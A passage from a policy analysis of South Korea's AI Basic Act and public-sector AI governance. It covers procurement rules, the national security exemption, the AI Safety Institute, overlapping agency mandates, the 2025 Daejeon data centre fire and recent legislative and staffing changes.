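Article 27 of the Act provides for national ethics principles, and ministries jointly published *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) on 21 August. It sets out common values for everyone who develops or uses AI and addresses concerns including excessive dependence on AI, weaker human autonomy and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions. These principles are separate from the Interior Ministry's ethics standards for public-sector AI, which the AI Action Plan scheduled for June 2026.

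Ethics standards can still be useful because they can cover systems in which an official makes the final decision, which the Science Ministry's guideline largely leaves out of the high-impact category. But a welfare applicant would need a binding rule to force an agency to reconsider its decision.

### Buying AI, and the security exclusion

Even agencies that are only users of AI have duties when they buy it. Under Article 35, they must give priority consideration to high-impact products that have been through an impact assessment. This gives suppliers a commercial incentive to do an assessment that is otherwise close to voluntary, though the strength of the incentive depends on how much weight agencies give the assessment.

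In December 2025, legislators passed amendments that added a broader preference. Agencies must give priority consideration to AI products and services when they make purchases for their work. If an agency loses money on AI it bought this way, the responsible officials are not liable unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to The Asia Business Daily. An industry association checks which products qualify, and a technical body helps with the technical review. The public-sector provisions take effect on 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim.

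The liability rule addresses a common fear among officials that a failed experiment will lead to an audit. But combined with the buying preference, it pushes agencies to adopt AI before they have to carry out their own impact assessments. The city in the example could have bought its system under the new preference in August 2026 and used it for six months before it had to assess the system's impact.

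An amendment to the AI Basic Act passed in October 2026 will also require public bodies that build AI training data with government money to connect that data to AI Hub, a shared collection, and make it available there (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*).

Article 4(2) exempts AI for defence or national security from the whole Act if a presidential decree designates it. Lee Geon-tae, a member of the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, objected in December 2024 that this seemed to remove half of the law's coverage, and that agencies could use such a broad purpose to avoid regulation. Kim Kyung-man, a Science Ministry official, replied that the European law also excludes security, and that security agencies discuss the subject among themselves in a separate forum.

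Yang gives the extreme example of a program that collects and analyses citizens' biometric data without permission, which might escape the Act if its purpose were national security. The need for a decree limits the exclusion somewhat, since an agency can't declare its own system exempt. But the government writes the decree, so it decides how much of its own AI to leave out. There would be no obvious basis for excluding an ordinary benefits system.

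### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body, before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Article 12 of the Act later gave it a legal basis. Its statutory purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. It mainly researches risks, evaluation methods and standards, and works with similar institutes abroad. In 2025 it tested AI agents jointly with several of them.

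The institute's clearest role in the Act's regulatory system is technical. The Science Ministry assigned it to draft the guideline for Article 32, which requires operators of the most powerful systems to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. Operators report the results to the science minister. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to issue fines and order systems offline.

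Article 32 probably covers little of the AI that officials use. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad effects on life, safety or rights. Park wrote in early 2026 that no Korean model reached the computing threshold, so the Korean models on the government's common infrastructure would have been outside Article 32, however many officials used them. A small model that wrongly refuses benefits could harm citizens more than a very large one that summarises minutes.

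*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, proposed dropping the computing threshold. It recommended that the Assembly amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate AI systems already in use, including those in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings. This would suit public agencies well, because errors in an AI system used for welfare may appear only once it is used with real applicants.

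Articles 31 to 35 don't require an agency to send a system to the institute before using it. Testing a government system would therefore depend on an agreement between the agency and the institute, or on another law. The Act also doesn't give the institute a formal link to the Digital Platform Government Committee, so the two bodies had no duty under the Act to work together.

### Objections and proposed changes

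When the Science Ministry put the draft enforcement decree out for comment in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. The ministry told industry that the high-impact rules were for future risks and that few systems currently met the definition, apart from highly automated cars. To civil society groups, that answer comes close to conceding their point, since agencies already use AI that influences decisions about people.

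Civic groups and technology companies both have reason to dislike the Act's treatment of users. Civic groups want protection for the citizens whom AI affects. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of organisations that build AI into their own services, and to reserve the word "user" for the person who ultimately receives the service. Under that definition, a public agency that built AI into a service would be harder to classify as a user.

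The National AI Strategy Committee accepted much of this criticism. Its AI Action Plan tells the Science Ministry to amend the Act to protect affected people and to divide duties more clearly between AI developers, distributors and users. The ministry has set up a task force. Park, whose earlier drafting work served as a prototype for this part of the plan, proposes shifting responsibility for impact assessments to the organisations that use AI, starting with public bodies. This would bring the AI Basic Act into line with the separate law on public administration.

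On 21 July 2026 Chae Hyun-il and 11 other members of the Assembly introduced a bill that would amend the Act to require public bodies to review the security of AI before using it, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act introduced in about six weeks. By 7 August seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public comment, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

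## Where mandates overlapped and coordination failed

### Too many bodies

The OECD lists eight bodies that share responsibility for AI in the South Korean government: the National AI Committee, the Interior and Science ministries, the National Information Society Agency, the National Intelligence Service, the privacy regulator, a research institute on the information society, and an agency that promotes the IT industry. The list leaves out the Digital Platform Government Committee, the state auditor and the AI Safety Institute, all of which helped guide or check AI projects.

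A privacy regulator and an industry promotion agency rarely do the same job, so having many bodies isn't a problem in itself. The overlap was clearest in the guidance they issued. An agency planning a chatbot in 2025 could consult the Interior Ministry's guide to ChatGPT, the intelligence service's security guidelines, the Digital Platform Government Committee's guidelines on large models, the privacy regulator's guidelines on using personal data to train AI, and an ethics guidebook from the National Information Society Agency and the communications regulator.

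The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* called for clearer mandates on AI, partly so that agencies would get coherent guidance. It also recommended reviewing all the coordinating bodies to remove duplication, and warned that new committees could create new silos when governments change. The review was favourable overall, and South Korea ranked first of 33 countries for AI maturity in government, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. But countries score points for having strategies and oversight bodies, so a country with many committees can score well whether or not those committees work together.

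The OECD also worried that each president brings a new digital programme, which can disrupt projects and waste the money already spent on them. Park Geun-hye had Government 3.0, Moon Jae-in the Digital New Deal and Yoon the Digital Platform Government. The aims have changed less. The Interior Ministry's master plan for 2021 to 2025 already promised that people would submit information only once and be told about benefits, and Yoon's committee and the AI Action Plan later repeated those promises. These reforms may simply be hard, but restarting the programme every few years can't have helped.

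The government has since added more bodies. It launched a cross-ministry council on AI adoption in January 2026, according to Financial News' *Government Launches Cross-Ministerial AX Council* (2026), and the support centre for public AI projects followed in April. In the autumn it set up a unit of software developers to build AI services for citizens.

The developers' unit is probably the most likely to cause friction. Its remit covers AI services for the public and the public sector's adoption of AI, as 박 (2026) reported in *정부 개발자 조직 '국민AI서비스혁신추진단' 9월 출범*. President Lee's list of national tasks gives the Interior Ministry almost the same job, yet the Science Ministry chose the unit's head, Kim Se-woong, a former vice president of Kakao. The unit's 26 private-sector developers, about 43 per cent of its staff, will build services in-house instead of outsourcing them, according to iNews24.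 This could fix a weakness in government IT, but it also means that two ministries now run programmes to build AI for public services.

People outside government can't easily check how much of this work overlaps, because South Korea has no full public register of government AI projects. The AI Hub website includes some examples, but agencies don't have to report theirs. The United States requires an inventory that is updated at least once a year. The lack of a register affected the OECD's research. None of the 13 institutions it surveyed reported using AI in procurement, but the OECD found a tool for drafting procurement documents elsewhere in the public sector.

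The intelligence service may have the most complete list of public-sector AI projects. In 2025 it began surveying all AI projects for 2023 to 2027 in ministries, metropolitan governments and public institutions. The survey was meant to inform new security guidelines, amid concern about foreign models such as China's DeepSeek. A security survey wouldn't necessarily record whether a system treats people fairly, and an intelligence service has little reason to publish the results. The OECD recommended a public record of each system's data, decision-making logic and safeguards. The Interior Ministry's 2026 rule on listing services that use AI is a step towards this, though agencies still have to produce complete lists.

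### The Daejeon fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a worker was moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room at the government's data centre in Daejeon when one of them caught fire. The fire burned out a single server room, but all 709 government systems in the centre stopped. Staff restored 693 of them on site by 14 November and moved the other 16 to a centre in Daegu. The last systems came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The Cabinet approved 178.2 billion won from reserve funds for the recovery.

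The worker was moving the batteries to make the building safer. According to the National AI Strategy Committee's redesign paper, the centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, but began keeping batteries in the server rooms after adopting a cloud system in 2012. It started moving them back only in 2024.

The committee blamed neglected safety, missing backup systems and poor governance. It found maintenance failures that one organisation could have fixed alone, and coordination failures that required agreement among several organisations to fix.

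| What went wrong | What the committee found | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries stood near servers | 69.5 per cent of public sites running the two most important classes of system had no separate battery room | Maintenance |
| Equipment was old | 45.4 per cent of the equipment for these systems had passed its intended service life | Maintenance |
| No system ran live at two sites | Agencies set up backups as their budgets allowed, without a common standard | Both |
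| An agency couldn't get a backup for a top-class system | It asked in March 2024, and the data centre service told it to wait for a policy decision | Coordination |
| Nobody managed the overall risk | The data centre service ran the infrastructure and ministries ran the software | Coordination |

The fire was mainly a maintenance failure. The government had tightened the rules for private data centres after a fire at the company SK C&C in October 2022, but its own centre still fell short three years later. The Interior Ministry runs the government's data centres and leads on digital government policy, so it probably didn't need another ministry's agreement to move the batteries sooner. Poor coordination does more to explain why the recovery took 95 days. The agency that asked for a backup in 2024 had seen the danger 18 months before the fire, but it couldn't act on its own.

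Three days after the fire, the committee blamed the division of e-government among three bodies, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Vows to End Siloed E-Government Systems*. The Interior Ministry ran the data centres, the Science Ministry certified the security of cloud services, and the intelligence service set rules for network security. These separate rules don't explain why the batteries were in the server room, but they may have discouraged agencies from keeping copies of their systems in private clouds, which could have shortened the outage.

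The committee approved the redesign and the AI Action Plan at the same meeting in February 2026, according to Lee's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*. The government will close the Daejeon centre by 2030. Classified data will stay in government or public data centres, while most other systems will move to private clouds. Each system will have a target recovery time: an hour at most for the resident register, 3 to 12 hours for essential public services, and one to five days for important administrative systems such as budgeting.

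In 2026 the government planned to build 134 backup systems for 306 billion won. More than two thirds of the money was for 13 systems that run live at two sites, so that a service can continue if one site fails. These cost far more per system than the others, so the government can't protect every system in the same way.

To improve coordination, the committee proposed a joint unit under the science minister, in his role as deputy prime minister. Staff from the Science, Interior and budget ministries would review how agencies build and run their systems and whether they are ready for a crisis.

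One member of the committee's task force had wanted to go much further, arguing in November 2025 that the basic problem was the division between those who set technology strategy and those who digitise the government. The member proposed a single ministry or agency for both. The new body would also take over information security, given the intelligence service's focus on secrecy and defence. Ha Jung-woo, then the president's AI secretary and co-leader of the task force, suggested a national chief technology officer who would oversee an organisation for AI in government.

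The Interior Ministry wanted to examine IT spending and security standards before anyone discussed moving responsibilities. The intelligence service said that the president's national security bodies should lead on cloud security and that the task force should suggest only a general direction. Both were protecting their own authority, but the Interior Ministry's position had merit because moving an office to another ministry doesn't add backup servers. The final plan deferred merging the two functions to a long-term redesign.

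The preference for private clouds also calls for some caution. The task force included executives from Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud. They knew how to keep large systems running, but they weren't neutral on whether the government should run its own, because their companies could all gain business from a move to private clouds.

The maintenance work has gone fastest. The Daejeon centre finished moving its batteries in January 2026, and a stricter battery standard for public data centres took effect on 11 February. Asia Economy reported that by May the committee was giving priority to the 134 backup systems, and that the Interior Ministry was working with the Science Ministry and the intelligence service on a cloud plan due by the end of the year. The joint unit was due in March but doesn't appear in Asia Economy's account of the committee's progress.

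### Four months without two key officials

In early 2026 national AI policy depended heavily on three people: the president's AI secretary, the Strategy Committee's full-time vice chair and the science minister. Two of them left within a week to run in the 3 June by-elections. Ha, the AI secretary, left on 29 April, and Lim Moon-young, the vice chair, on 6 May.

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon also took over the vice chair's work. His ministry was already responsible for research, telecoms, the postal service and cybersecurity, and people in the industry worried that he had too much to do, according to DigitalToday. The double role also weakened the committee as a check on ministries. Bae chaired its first progress review of the AI Action Plan, although his own ministry leads more of the plan's recommendations than any other. Experts took part in the review, which reduces the problem but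 doesn't remove it. The council of chief AI officers also lost its usual chair, the AI secretary.

In June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다*, reported that the government had picked Lee Ki-hyuk of Amazon Web Services as the next secretary, but he didn't get the post. By 6 August the post had been empty for 100 days, and people in the industry weren't even hearing rumours about candidates, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*. On 30 August the presidential office named Lee Hae-min, a National Assembly member who had worked at Google, as AI secretary. It also brought Ha back as the committee's vice chair.

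Ha gave a mixed account of how the vacancies had affected the committee. At his first press briefing, he credited Bae with keeping its work going, iNews24 reported, but he also said that tasks needing quick progress had not received enough attention, according to the outlet's question-and-answer report. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, was harsher in *[시론] AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (2026), arguing that the industry had moved from chatbots to AI agents during those months while the government's strategy documents were still based on older assumptions.

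Work inside the ministries continued, however. The Interior Ministry kept extending On-AI to new agencies, and ministries jointly published the national ethics principles in August. The vacancies probably did more harm to work that only the committee could do, such as its redesign of procurement. The committee's full-time vice chair left in early May, and the redesign was due in June.

The appointments came with a promise of a clearer division of labour, but accounts of it differ.

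| | DigitalToday, May | 장, 30 August | Ha, 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI secretary | Sets the national agenda | Coordinates ministries | Plans the agenda, and coordinates and supports ministries |
| Strategy Committee | Designs policy across government | Develops long-term strategy with industry and researchers | Leads large projects and settles disputes between ministries |
| Science Ministry | Manages budgets and projects | Carries out projects | Carries out policy, like other ministries |

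The August account by 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* included a warning that unclear boundaries could lead several organisations to review the same project and add steps to each decision. Roles already overlap in Ha's version, where both the secretary and the committee coordinate ministries. Jie (2026), in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*, described the presidential office's job slightly differently, as long-term planning and monitoring. The three-way split gives the Interior Ministry no place of its own, although the ministry leads on AI in public services and 장 noted that such services would need its cooperation.

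In September the government appointed new senior officials at the Science Ministry and the committee to strengthen execution and coordination, according to ZDNet Korea. On 2 October Lee Hae-min chaired the council of chief AI officers for the first time and opened it to more agencies, as 박 (2026) reported in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*. Ha returned with experience, having helped launch the committee and led its work on the fire. His return also means the system still relies on a few people, any of whom could leave before the next election.

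### Hundreds of competing bills

Lawmakers and the government have also been writing AI rules in many places at once. The current National Assembly received 477 bills that mentioned AI between its opening in 2024 and 19 October 2026, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The previous Assembly received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate is now about 4.7 times as high. The count overstates the conflict, since a bill can mention AI without regulating it. Still, a company or agency could face different definitions and duties in each new law.

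On 6 November 2026 the Strategy Committee approved a framework for AI legislation, which ministries had been discussing since at least May. Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its detailed rules before proposing a new one. They should also clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding more.

Defence and national security are the main exception. The AI Basic Act excludes them, so the government will first consider separate legislation. This could eventually bring rules to the Act's largest gap, but the security agencies would probably strongly influence the drafting. The framework also allows separate laws where industry needs them quickly, as with AI data centres, and the Assembly had passed a data centre law by May. Ministries can also seek quick legislation when AI misuse threatens people's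 lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it.

The reworked law on AI in public administration fits the framework well because legislators built it from an older law. Under the AI Action Plan, the Science Ministry is also to amend the AI Basic Act to protect people affected by AI decisions. This will be harder, because any real protection would probably give companies or agencies new duties. If ministries put legal predictability for business first, welfare applicants could wait a long time for a right to challenge AI decisions.

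*기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) describes the framework as a reference to consult before legislating. The committee will help ministries use it and check whether they do, but it can't stop members of the Assembly from introducing their own bills. Lee Hae-min's move to the presidential office may make these bills harder to limit, since people in the industry told 장 that the Assembly was losing one of its main experts on AI law. After a month, it is too early to know whether the framework has reduced the number of new bills.

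### One strong coordinator or a lead ministry

Ha wants a strong coordinator. In his inaugural speech he called the Strategy Committee the country's highest control tower for AI policy, as 안 (2026) reported in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*. Lee Hae-min made a related argument in October, that walls between ministries slow good policies down. The best evidence for their view is the agency that asked for a backup in 2024 and had to wait for a policy, because someone with authority over both the data centre and the agencies could have made the decision.

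But the committee lacks the power to approve budgets, which would be the most useful one for this job. Britain's digital service takes part in approving government IT budgets, and in the United States one White House office handles both digital policy and budget approval. Ha said that his committee could comment on AI budgets, but that the budget ministry would still decide them. The committee can also influence ministries through their annual evaluation. These powers could make ministries more cooperative, but they don't let the committee pay for a backup system that a ministry doesn't want to fund.

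The OECD makes a good case for leadership by the Interior Ministry. The ministry manages the resident register and oversees local government, so it can build digital methods into ordinary administration. It also has decades of experience, and other public bodies recognise it as the leader. Its data-sharing system, on trial since September 2026, serves 848 public bodies and had 54,768 shared datasets by October, according to 김. The ministry is now doing something close to what the Digital Platform Government Committee set out to do in 2022.

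The fire is the main argument against leaving everything to the ministry, since it started in the ministry's own data centre after the risk had been known for years. A lead ministry needs someone outside it to inspect its work and force a decision when agencies disagree. The Strategy Committee could do this well, as long as the science minister isn't also running it.

The committee is moving further into running projects. Ha said in September that it would organise its work around projects instead of subcommittees (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*). In November it approved seven task forces with their own targets and deadlines. One task force must examine how AI data centres could fail and recover, which is a sensible response to the fire. Another must develop three AI services using South Korean technology and introduce them at five or more public or industrial sites. The Interior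 Ministry and the Science Ministry's new unit are already building AI services for the public sector, so the committee could end up competing with the organisations it is supposed to coordinate.
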